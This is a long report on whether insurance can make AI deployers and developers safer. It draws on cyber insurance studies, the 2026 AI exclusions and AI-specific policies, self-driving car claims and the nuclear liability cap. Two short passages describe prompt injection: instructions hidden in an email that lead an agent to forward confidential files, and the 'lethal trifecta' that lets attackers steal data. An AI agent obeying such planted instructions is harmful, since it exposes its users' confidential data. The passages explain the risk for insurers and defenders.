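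It is hard to tell how much security has suffered, because the interviews can't show how many later attacks a written report would have prevented. Some lawyers said that oral advice worked just as well, and that investigators' recommendations were often obvious or an attempt to sell more services. The interviews also turned up signs of change, including a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it received the report. But law firms' advice remains cautious. In 2025 Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* suggested that companies control who receives updates from an investigation and how they are delivered.

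Schwarcz and colleagues propose to protect investigators' work from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about the attack. Companies would then have less reason to avoid putting findings in writing, but they could not hide everything. Trout also favours compulsory disclosure, and accepts that insurers are unlikely to solve this problem by themselves.

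### Scanning and required controls

Trout thinks the rest of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument describes an earlier stage of the market. Insurers no longer rely only on an annual questionnaire. Many now scan the parts of a customer's network visible from the internet throughout the year. They also get information from the large cloud companies that host their customers' systems.

Scanning lets an insurer act before an attack. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and explained how to fix it. But Pain and Romanosky, whose publisher is an association of insurers, acknowledge that scans show only part of a company's security. From outside the network, an insurer can find an unpatched server but may not be able to tell whether the company's backups work.

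Insurers have also largely agreed on a few required controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an intruder. Trout takes this agreement as proof that insurers can identify safeguards that stay useful even as attackers adapt. Some evidence supports requiring multi-factor authentication. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that Pain and Romanosky cite, it could have prevented four of six American breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people.

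Insurers can require a control more easily than they can check that a customer uses it properly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature yet never developed the means to verify customers' safeguards. That seems too sweeping, since insurers can verify some safeguards with a scan. The claim is more accurate for controls inside a network, which include many of the most important ones.

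Trout adds that even a crude premium can restrain a company's activity level, because it rises with the scale of the business. This works only if the insurer measures the activity that creates the risk. An AI deployer might let an agent handle ten times as many customer requests to cut costs, while its revenue stays the same. A premium based on revenue wouldn't rise, but one based on the number of requests would.

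### Did insured companies suffer fewer attacks?

Surveys suggest that insurers' demands lead companies to spend more on security. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 76% of companies said they had invested more in their defences to apply for cyber insurance. In another survey, by Delinea, 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both firms sell security products, so they benefit from these findings.

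Premier's *Economics of Cyber Policies for Critical Care* describes a survey of 116 hospitals, published by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. According to FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool*, 80% of respondents had added safeguards, staff or audits to qualify for cover or lower their premiums. The hospitals belonged to only ten health systems. The figure also doesn't show whether attacks became rarer, and some hospitals would presumably have added the same safeguards anyway.

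*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares cyber insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums that they pay out in claims. Over eight years, the best-performing quarter of insurers had loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. The paper argues that accurate pricing alone can't explain so large a difference, and that choosing customers carefully, requiring safeguards and advising on security must also have helped.

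A low loss ratio is weak evidence of safer customers. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $50,000 in claims for a company. If it charges $100,000, the expected loss ratio is 50%. If it charges $141,000, the ratio falls by 29%, to about 35%, although the company is no safer. An insurer can also lower its ratio by turning away risky companies, which then suffer the same attacks uninsured or insured elsewhere. Luck also affects the ratio. A ranking redone each year puts insurers that happened to avoid the worst attacks in the best quarter, and the gap between that quarter and the rest tends to widen in a year with many large claims.

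Better evidence comes from Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose research Pain and Romanosky summarise. Ning used a large broker's data on American policies sold between 2019 and 2022, along with security scores that outside firms calculate from scans. These scores help predict breaches. SecurityScorecard, which sells them, says that companies with its lowest grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its highest.

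Insurers made little use of the scores. A company's answers about its own security helped predict whether it obtained cover, but its score did not, and the score had no meaningful effect on its premium. Insurers limited their risk mainly by capping how much cover they sold, especially to large companies. These findings support Schwarcz and Wolff's view on pricing. The analysis of who obtained cover used data from 2021 and 2022, so it describes the market after the ransomware losses. Insurers may have used scans more since then, which the study would not capture.

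Ning also found no evidence that buying insurance made companies riskier, as measured by either their security scores or their chance of an incident. *MythBusters*, a study by the insurance broker Marsh with St. Gallen, similarly found no evidence that cyber insurance raised the risk of a ransomware attack. It used more than a decade of records on clients with revenue below $1 billion, and compared companies before and after they bought insurance with similar companies that never bought it.

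These studies compare companies that have cover with companies that don't, a comparison missing for most older lines of insurance. Marsh profits from selling insurance, and both studies involve St. Gallen and brokers' data, so they may not be fully independent. But companies have more reason to tell their broker about an attack once they have a policy that covers it, which probably biases the results against the studies' conclusion by making insured companies look worse. The same bias could also hide a real improvement, and neither study reports that companies became safer after buying cover.

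In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) is more pessimistic. Among the large listed American companies studied, those with cyber insurance had weaker security and suffered more attacks, and Oyima-Antseleve suggests that they had bought insurance instead of investing in defences. Some may have done so, but Ning found that companies already facing higher risks were more likely to buy insurance, which would produce the same pattern even if insurance changed nobody's behaviour.

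Comparing insured with uninsured companies can also miss harm that insurance does to both. If insurers help victims pay ransoms, criminals have more money and more reason to attack everyone. It is unclear how often this happens. The 65 specialists interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* disagreed about whether insured victims are more likely to pay. The paper's model suggests that the answer depends on the attack, for example on how long it would halt the victim's business.

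Insurance probably does more to limit the damage after an attack than to prevent one. The economic model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* predicts that insurance will usually lead a company to put less effort into preventing a breach but more into containing one. Pain and Romanosky cite industry data showing that about 52% of insurers' spending on claims goes to lawyers, investigators and other specialists who help with the response. This help is valuable to a small company with no response plan of its own, but less useful to customers whose medical records have already been stolen.

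### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI systems share some of the features that made cyber risk hard to price. They change quickly, and companies have little reason to publicise their failures. Even the victim may not know that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who writes malicious software with an AI tool, leaving the victim and its insurer no obvious sign of the tool's role. They also note that AI losses fall under several kinds of policy, so no single group of underwriters sees them all.

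Many companies also depend on the same few suppliers. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by selling policies in different regions, but a fault in a popular cloud service or AI model can affect customers everywhere at once. Cyber insurers have responded by setting low policy limits and excluding events such as state-sponsored attacks. Companies then bear the largest losses themselves, and insurers have less reason to help prevent them.

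Required safeguards can make this problem worse. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a leading seller of endpoint detection, crashed millions of computers worldwide. Trout puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. If insurers all required AI deployers to use the same monitoring tool, a fault in that tool could cause many losses at once.

The main difference is that many AI failures are accidents. An agent that misreads one kind of message isn't trying to get past the company's defences, so a safeguard that catches the mistake this month will probably catch it next month too, as long as the model and the work stay the same. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this could make AI risks easier to predict, but they expect rapid change to cancel the advantage except in narrow uses with a long record. They think insurers may well be able to build reliable models for visible and frequent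 accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

Some AI deployers do face attackers who adapt. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, for instance to forward confidential files, and an agent that reads the email may follow them. This is called prompt injection. An insurer covering such an agent has much the same problem as a cyber insurer, and would have to keep testing the agent against new attacks.

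AI has its clearest advantage in testing because, as Trout points out, an insurer can try out a system cheaply before agreeing to cover it. An insurer can learn little about the property manager's agent from the manager's claims record, but it could send the agent 3,000 invented reports of gas leaks in an afternoon. If the agent marked every one as urgent, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than one in 1,000 reports like those.

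The test would work only if the invented reports resembled real tenants' reports, including vague and misspelt ones. It would not show whether a person reads the requests marked routine, or how much an explosion would cost. The result applies only to the model tested, so if the developer replaces that model during the policy year, the insurer has to run the test again. That is still much cheaper than inspecting a large company's network.

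## Cover for AI deployers in 2026

An insurer can test an AI agent before covering it, but few deployers have dealt with an insurer that does. Most companies haven't bought a policy written for AI, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). These companies rely on ordinary liability policies instead. Many of those policies don't mention AI, and a growing number exclude it. A few insurers sell new policies that explicitly cover AI.

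### Older policies that don't mention AI

A general liability policy covers bodily injury whether a person or an AI agent made the mistake. If the property manager's agent marks a gas leak as routine and an explosion injures a tenant, the policy would normally pay, even though neither the insurer nor the property manager thought about AI when they agreed the price. Insurers call this silent cover. In 2025 Trout reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026.

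Silent cover gives a deployer little reason to be careful, because the price doesn't depend on what its AI does. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A 2025 survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's, the London insurance market, found that insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. The property manager therefore pays the same premium with or without a reviewer, as in the flat-premium case.

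Even a deployer with several policies may not be paid, because each insurer could say that another should pay. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report in which the insurer AXA XL set out four AI losses: a payment fraud using a faked video or voice, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI supplier. AXA XL says that each loss involves different policies, but not which policy pays for which loss.

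CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that pairs 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 pairs, the table marks 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. These totals make cover look scarcer than it is, because many of the pairs match a risk with a policy that never covered it. Patent infringement, for example, needs a specialist policy whether or not AI is involved. The risks with cover available include bodily injury and property damage, the harms in the gas explosion.

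### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the property manager.

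| ISO form | What it removes | Does it remove the gas explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) | Probably |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | No |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work | Probably not, because the manager sold no faulty product |

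All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a system trained on data with the "ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits this definition. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over which other systems do. One of Lyons's examples is a camera system that inspects parts on a production line and could pass thousands of defective ones before anyone noticed. It only sorts parts into good and bad, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a response. The property manager's agent also sorts, but it probably runs on a language model that can write text as well, so it would be hard to argue that it falls outside the definition.

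Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's exclusion removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI from several kinds of policy. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the exclusion extends to a company's staff training on AI, its dealings with AI suppliers and its public statements about AI. Under such wording, a deployer could lose its cover because the complaint against it mentions AI.

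CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. It lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax among the companies that filed. Filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, as distinct from systems that only generate content.

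The number of deployers that have lost cover is unclear. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. A record could be one policy or one insurer's form for many policies, so the count doesn't show how many policies exclude AI. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, who spent much of 2026 reading insurers' filings for RAND, had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions. According to Hinton, they found that the largest group of insurers had neither excluded AI nor explicitly covered it.

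### Policies that cover AI explicitly

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products that explicitly cover AI. The table describes five, based on that list and details from CSIS.

| Product | Launched | What it covers | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | An AI system performing below an agreed level | Munich Re |
| AXA XL endorsement | October 2024 | Corrupted training data, misuse of others' data, breaches of the EU's AI Act | AXA XL |
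| Armilla | April 2025 | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, breaches of regulations | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | Failures of AI agents | Insurers in the Lloyd's market |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over the use of generative AI | Insurers in the Lloyd's market |

Many deployers can't use AXA XL's endorsement, an addition to its cyber policy, because it covers companies that build or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, companies that design and sell policies and choose the customers while an insurer pays the claims. Such agents typically earn a commission on premiums. Unless they also share in profits or losses, they have less to gain from preventing accidents than the insurers behind them.

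AIUC, which writes cover of up to $50 million per customer, has published the most detail about its safety requirements. It ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard that it wrote and revises every quarter. To get a certificate, a company's agent must reach set scores in standardised tests, which a third party runs every quarter. The standard also calls for safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), such as filters that check whether source material supports an answer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author, Trout, works at AIUC, finds that three rival standards require or recommend testing but set no pass mark.

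A pass mark avoids one weakness of the English hospital discounts, which a hospital might earn for its paperwork. But the result still depends on the auditor, as the high score for Jensen Farms showed. AIUC has reason to want audits that find problems, since large claims would drive away the insurers that back it, but also to want many companies to pass.

Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and assesses a model before covering it. In an example the Financial Times gave when the policy launched, the cover could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It would not pay out if the chatbot had been 85% accurate from the start, so it would give the deployer no reason to improve that chatbot unless Armilla charged more for lower initial accuracy.

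Munich Re's aiSure works in a similar way but usually insures a guarantee that a seller makes to its customers. For example, the seller of a fraud-screening tool might guarantee that no more than 2% of the tool's decisions will be wrong. If the tool exceeds that rate, the seller compensates its customers and Munich Re reimburses the seller. Over 10,000 decisions, a 2% error rate means about 200 errors, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 30. A tool that makes 300 errors therefore almost certainly has a true error rate above 2%. An insurer can learn this from one customer's record, but it can learn little about a doctor from even seven years of claims. However, aiSure insures average accuracy, and a tool can be accurate on average and still make a few disastrous mistakes.

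Testudo's policy is closer to ordinary liability insurance. It is aimed at medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI, and covers lawsuits filed during the policy period. Testudo also compiles data on AI lawsuits, which can help it judge which industries and uses attract them. It is less clear that this data could identify the careful companies within an industry.

Leung and colleagues coded insurers' public claims, because the wording of signed policies is generally not available. Of the combinations of product and AI threat on which insurers take a position, they classed 53% as covered, 28% as unclear and 20% as excluded. They call the 53% an upper bound. It also doesn't mean that most AI risk is covered, because the count gives a small specialist policy the same weight as a standard exclusion that hundreds of insurers could adopt.

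### Do better safeguards lower the price?

There is more evidence that insurers refuse careless customers than that they charge careful ones less. AIUC requires an audit, and CSIS reports that before offering cover, underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask applicants structured questions about how they govern their AI. Such screening isn't general practice. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, the financial adviser Panos Leledakis says he can't confirm that AI governance is yet a standard or decisive criterion.

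In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommended that insurers use an agent's test scores in setting premiums and give discounts for particular safeguards. Several insurers co-wrote the paper, so the recommendation suggests that these practices weren't yet common.

Leung and colleagues describe a safeguard that insurers could easily reward. An AI agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send messages outside the company. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because it lets an attacker use prompt injection to steal the data. Filters stop most known attacks of this kind, but a deployer can rule them out by removing any one of the three abilities. An insurer can check those permissions about as easily as it can check whether a fuel tank has a double wall. In Michigan, insurers charged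 several times more to cover old single-walled tanks, and owners replaced them. Leung and colleagues find that the AI insurance products on sale don't appear to price the data theft risk directly.

Small deployers are the least likely to get an inspection. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. For a business with a $5,000 premium, an extra 10% is $500, which wouldn't pay for an audit. Automated tests would cost much less, so they are probably the only inspections insurers could afford for most small deployers.

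### Few claims against deployers

In their September 2026 RAND report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. By Hinton's account, 599 of the incidents (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training their models improperly. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, says deployers "barely register" in these data. Even if the other 99 lawsuits were all against deployers, that would be very few for a country with millions of businesses.

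Other counts are higher. A report described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* found more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, only 23% of them patent or copyright claims. CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone. These researchers evidently count different things as AI lawsuits, and insurers can't yet use any of their counts to determine how often deployers get sued.

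Lawsuits may also be a poor guide to harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares AI incidents with opinions by American federal courts. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 15% of the incidents, but similar topics made up less than 5% of the opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents and had no clear counterpart in the opinions. People may never learn that a hiring system wrongly rejected them, and many disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion.

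Insurers may not recognise AI losses in the claims they receive. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data. Allianz says that many AI losses are recorded as cyber or product liability claims, and that most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. It calls the confirmed losses "the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but the claims data can't show how many more there are.

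This is worse for experience rating than the usual problem of rare claims, because insurers don't even know the average claim rate for similar deployers. Suppose an insurer covers 500 deployers for a year and receives no claims. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6% a year, using the usual 95% upper bound of three divided by the number of policies. If each claim is $2 million, the annual premium needed to cover expected claims could be anything from almost nothing to $12,000.

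Insurers also could not tell from claims which safeguards work. At a rate of 0.6%, a thousand deployers without reviewers would have about six claims a year. If reviewers halve the risk, a thousand deployers with reviewers would have about three, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Small losses are probably more common, but insurers rarely hear of them. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds, the airline had to pay him 812 Canadian dollars, far less than a typical business deductible. An insurer would learn much more by asking deployers for records of such mistakes than by waiting for a large claim. But deployers would be reluctant to share records that could raise their premiums, just as some employers hide workplace injuries to keep theirs down.

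Tests can supply part of what claims can't. Suppose tenants send the property manager 40 reports of gas leaks a year, the agent marks one in a hundred of them as routine, and one in ten of those leaks explodes. Then:

expected loss = 40 × 1/100 × 1/10 × $2 million = $80,000 a year

The insurer can get the first number from the manager's records and the second by testing the agent. It has to get the other two from outside sources, such as gas companies and past court awards. With all four, it could price an agent that has never caused a claim. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues for pricing at this level of detail, by customer, task and the record of what the agent did, because the same agent can cause very different losses in different settings.

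### Self-driving cars have claims per mile

Self-driving cars are the main AI systems for which insurers already have a useful claims record. In 2024 the driverless taxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's records for human drivers.

| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
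| Property damage | 9 | 78 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, even though two injury claims is a small number. If Waymo's true average over that distance were more than about seven claims, a result as low as two would be very unlikely, so its cars probably cause at least 70% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo benefits from this finding. It also drives in only a few cities, so the result may not hold for other companies or for icy roads.

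Some insurers have started to offer discounts based on such data. In January 2026 Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate for miles driven with the company's Full Self-Driving software, which the owner still has to supervise, starting in Arizona. The discount encourages owners to use the software more, which reduces accidents only if the supervised software drives more safely than the owner does alone. The discount doesn't directly reward Tesla for making the software safer, though cheaper insurance may help Tesla sell cars.

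The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes lighter rules for autonomous vehicles that are demonstrably safer, and stronger oversight of AI agents. Safety is easier to demonstrate for cars because a mile in one car is much like a mile in another. Crashes are also hard to hide, and frequent enough to reveal a bad software update. Human drivers generate about three property damage claims per million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would have about 30 claims a month, and if an update doubled that, the insurer would notice within a month or two. A faulty update to the model behind thousands of property managers' agents might go unnoticed until there was a serious accident, such as a building explosion.

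### The model underneath

A deployer's insurer can inspect how the deployer uses a model but usually not the model itself. The developer decides when to change the model and knows far more about its weaknesses. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers can't properly evaluate the most advanced models. Developers restrict access to some of them, and their scores on public tests are too high to distinguish one from another, so insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk". This is a smaller problem for an ordinary deployer, because the insurer can still test the finished agent on the deployer's own task and repeat the test when the model changes.

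Contracts with developers leave most of the loss with the deployer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. If the property manager pays $6,000 a year for the model behind its agent, it could recover at most $6,000 from the developer after an explosion that causes $2 million in losses. An insurer that pays the claim can normally pursue the developer in the manager's place, but the same limit applies. Large companies often accept these terms too, because they have only a handful of developers to choose from.

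The limit has exceptions. The large developers promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses promises with no upper limit. These may mostly be the same intellectual property promises. The limit doesn't stop injured tenants from suing the developer directly, because they never agreed to the contract.

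These contracts put the deployer in the opposite position to aircraft owners before 1994, who could pass much of their loss to the manufacturer. A deployer that can recover only 0.3% of its loss keeps almost the whole benefit of its own precautions, unless its insurer covers the loss. The developer saves almost nothing under the contract by fixing a fault in the model, even if the fix would cost far less than employing reviewers at thousands of companies.

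When many policyholders use the same model, a single fault can also cause losses for all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the property manager, each with a 4% annual chance of a $2 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 40 claims a year, or $80 million, and would pay more than 55 claims in only about one year in a hundred. Now suppose that one percentage point of each company's risk comes from a fault in the model they all use. The insurer still expects an average of 40 claims a year, but about once in a hundred years the fault appears and all 1,000 companies suffer a loss. The insurer then owes about $2 billion, equal to 25 years of expected claims.

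A fault would rarely harm every customer, but it could harm a great many, because three developers account for more than 80% of the models that businesses use through paid APIs. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the losses that would then build up across insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

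*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, because no single deployer can control them. But a deployer can still catch some of the model's mistakes, so excluding all of these losses goes too far. If all 1,000 companies in the example had reviewers who caught half of the mistakes, the shared fault would cause about 500 losses instead of 1,000. An insurer that charged deployers less for having safeguards that work whatever the model does would reduce both its everyday claims and its losses in its worst year.

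Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply. After an explosion, the insurer could blame the model, while the property manager could blame its own badly written instructions to the agent, an error the policy would cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell which caused the loss. And a policy that excluded hallucinations would not cover one of the main losses deployers buy AI insurance for.

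### Do exclusions make deployers more careful?

In theory, an exclusion can make a solvent deployer safer. If silent cover at a flat premium removed the property manager's reason to hire the reviewer, as Abraham and Schwarcz's argument implies, an exclusion restores it.

A property manager with only $1 million in assets would still go without the reviewer, so an explosion would be as likely as before. The exclusion might lead this firm to adopt cheaper safeguards, but it would also reduce the victims' compensation from $2 million to $1 million.

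An exclusion can change behaviour only if the deployer knows about it. Kenneally says that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it. Such a company has no more reason to be careful than before and no cover if its AI causes harm. A regulator could reduce this problem cheaply by requiring insurers to tell customers prominently when they add an AI exclusion.

CSIS argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", because an insurer that excludes AI no longer sets conditions for using it safely. This objection is stronger against permanent exclusions than against those of 2026. Most general liability insurers weren't inspecting AI in the first place, so few deployers have stopped being inspected. Exclusions may even lead to more inspections. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects companies to buy back the cover they lose,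 and a deployer that buys it from AIUC has to pass an audit. Cyber insurance developed in much the same order, with exclusions first and separate policies later.

Most deployers haven't bought such a policy, however, and many may choose to go without. Some will use AI less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors. CSIS treats slower adoption as a drawback of exclusions. It is a drawback where the AI would have done more good than harm, but the small oil producers that left Texas show that driving out some activity can also reduce harm substantially.

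Exclusions could also make AI accidents harder to study. If a policy covers a clerk's mistake but not an AI agent's, a deployer has a reason to keep poor records of what its agent did. The victim's lawyer has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, since mentioning it could mean the insurer doesn't pay the damages. Insurers would then see even fewer claims labelled as AI and have less evidence for pricing the policies meant to replace the lost cover. To get this evidence, insurers could offer to cover AI losses on condition that the deployer keeps full logs.

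Research on this market has not yet established how insurance affects deployers' spending on safety. Leung and colleagues compare insurance products with AI threats, and Romanosky and Robinson compare insurers' filings with incidents and lawsuits. Neither method can show whether a deployer hires more reviewers or restricts its agents because of its insurance. The spread of exclusions could allow a good test. Regulators approve them state by state, and insurers normally add them when a policy is renewed, so similar companies will lose silent cover months apart. Researchers could compare companies that have just renewed with companies that haven't, as Boomhower did with Texas oil producers, and use the agents' logs to see how often a person checks the agents' work.

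## Insuring AI developers, and the precedent of nuclear power

Only the developer can fix a faulty AI model, and a developer's insurer would have good reason to press for a fix. However, the largest developers have little commercial insurance, and insurers are reluctant to sell them more.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses in court (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even $300 million was only half a per cent of what it had raised. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, and EconoFact says it was reportedly using some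 of its own funds. Both companies may have changed their cover since.

Such limited cover barely weakens a developer's incentive to take care, because the developer would still pay most of a large claim. It also gives the insurer little influence, since a company that has raised $60 billion can do without $300 million of cover if it dislikes the conditions.

Developers also hold ordinary business policies, but these are unlikely to cover a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model helped attackers shut down a power grid would probably have to pay any damages itself.

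### Why a captive gives no outside check

OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive insurer, and Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive can cost less than a commercial policy, and it can buy reinsurance directly.

A captive creates little moral hazard, because the group still bears its own losses. The developer has nearly the same incentives as the solvent, uninsured property manager, which hired the reviewer, but that company knew its risk and a developer may not. Suppose a developer's managers believe that a new model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, when the true chance is 1%. An independent insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge about $10 million a year, which might make the managers reconsider. The captive answers to those managers, so it would probably charge $1 million, and even if it charged $10 million, the money would stay in the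 group.

A captive also cannot solve the problems that developers share. Each developer pays for safety research that also helps its competitors, and fears losing customers if it delays a release. Trout adds that a captive has little reason to protect its financial rating, since it has no other customers. A reinsurer that took on part of the risk might scrutinize the developer more closely, but only on the part it covered.

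### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of cover in the 1950s. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Wood explains in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that private insurers were willing to provide $60 million and the government added $500 million. The act capped liability at the total of $560 million, so victims could not sue a reactor's owner for more.

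The industry has since taken over the government's layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, reports in *Nuclear Insurance* that each site now carries $500 million of private liability cover, and that a second layer raises the total to more than $16 billion. The owners of all the country's reactors pay into this second layer only if an accident causes more than $500 million of damage. They then share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

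Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. Private insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that had the accident pays the same $100 million for it, only 1% of the damage. This shared layer therefore gives an operator about as much reason to worry about an accident at another company's reactor as at one of its own.

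Nobody in the industry owes anything for damage above the cap. Canada had a similar cap of 75 million Canadian dollars, which *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) describes as lower than any plausible estimate of the damage from a worst-case accident. The operator's expected liability under a cap is:

expected liability = sum, over all possible accidents, of (yearly chance × the smaller of the damage and the cap)

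Under a $16 billion liability cap, the industry pays no more in damages for a $100 billion accident than for a $16 billion one. A precaution that only made the worst accidents less severe would not reduce the industry's expected liability.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. An article from the Cato Institute (2002) lists it among the subsidies to nuclear power, which are mostly implicit and which the article puts at a total of tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The cap's share depends on the probability of an accident that exceeds it, which nobody knows well. If each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a $100 billion accident, protection from the $84 billion of liability above the cap would be worth about $8 million a year across 95 reactors. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be worth about $800 million a year.

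Private insurers are not much more willing to cover nuclear accidents than they were in 1957. They provided $60 million of coverage then and provide $500 million now, but prices have risen more than elevenfold, so the original amount would be roughly $700 million today.

### Were the insurers' odds better than the government's?

Trout argues that nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious accident better than the government did. According to Trout, their premiums implied about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated one every 20,000. If insurers could price reactor risk that well with so little data, they might be able to price the risk of AI catastrophes too.

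The figure comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. No insurer had stated it, so they inferred it from premiums. The average liability premium was $380,000 a year per reactor, of which about 30% went on expenses, leaving $266,000 for losses. A major accident would cost the liability insurers $73–93 million, so they would break even if one happened about every 280 to 350 reactor-years. Premiums for property damage implied one accident every 330 to 570 reactor-years. After adjusting for interest and refunds, Chernick and colleagues settled on about one in 400 reactor-years, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750.

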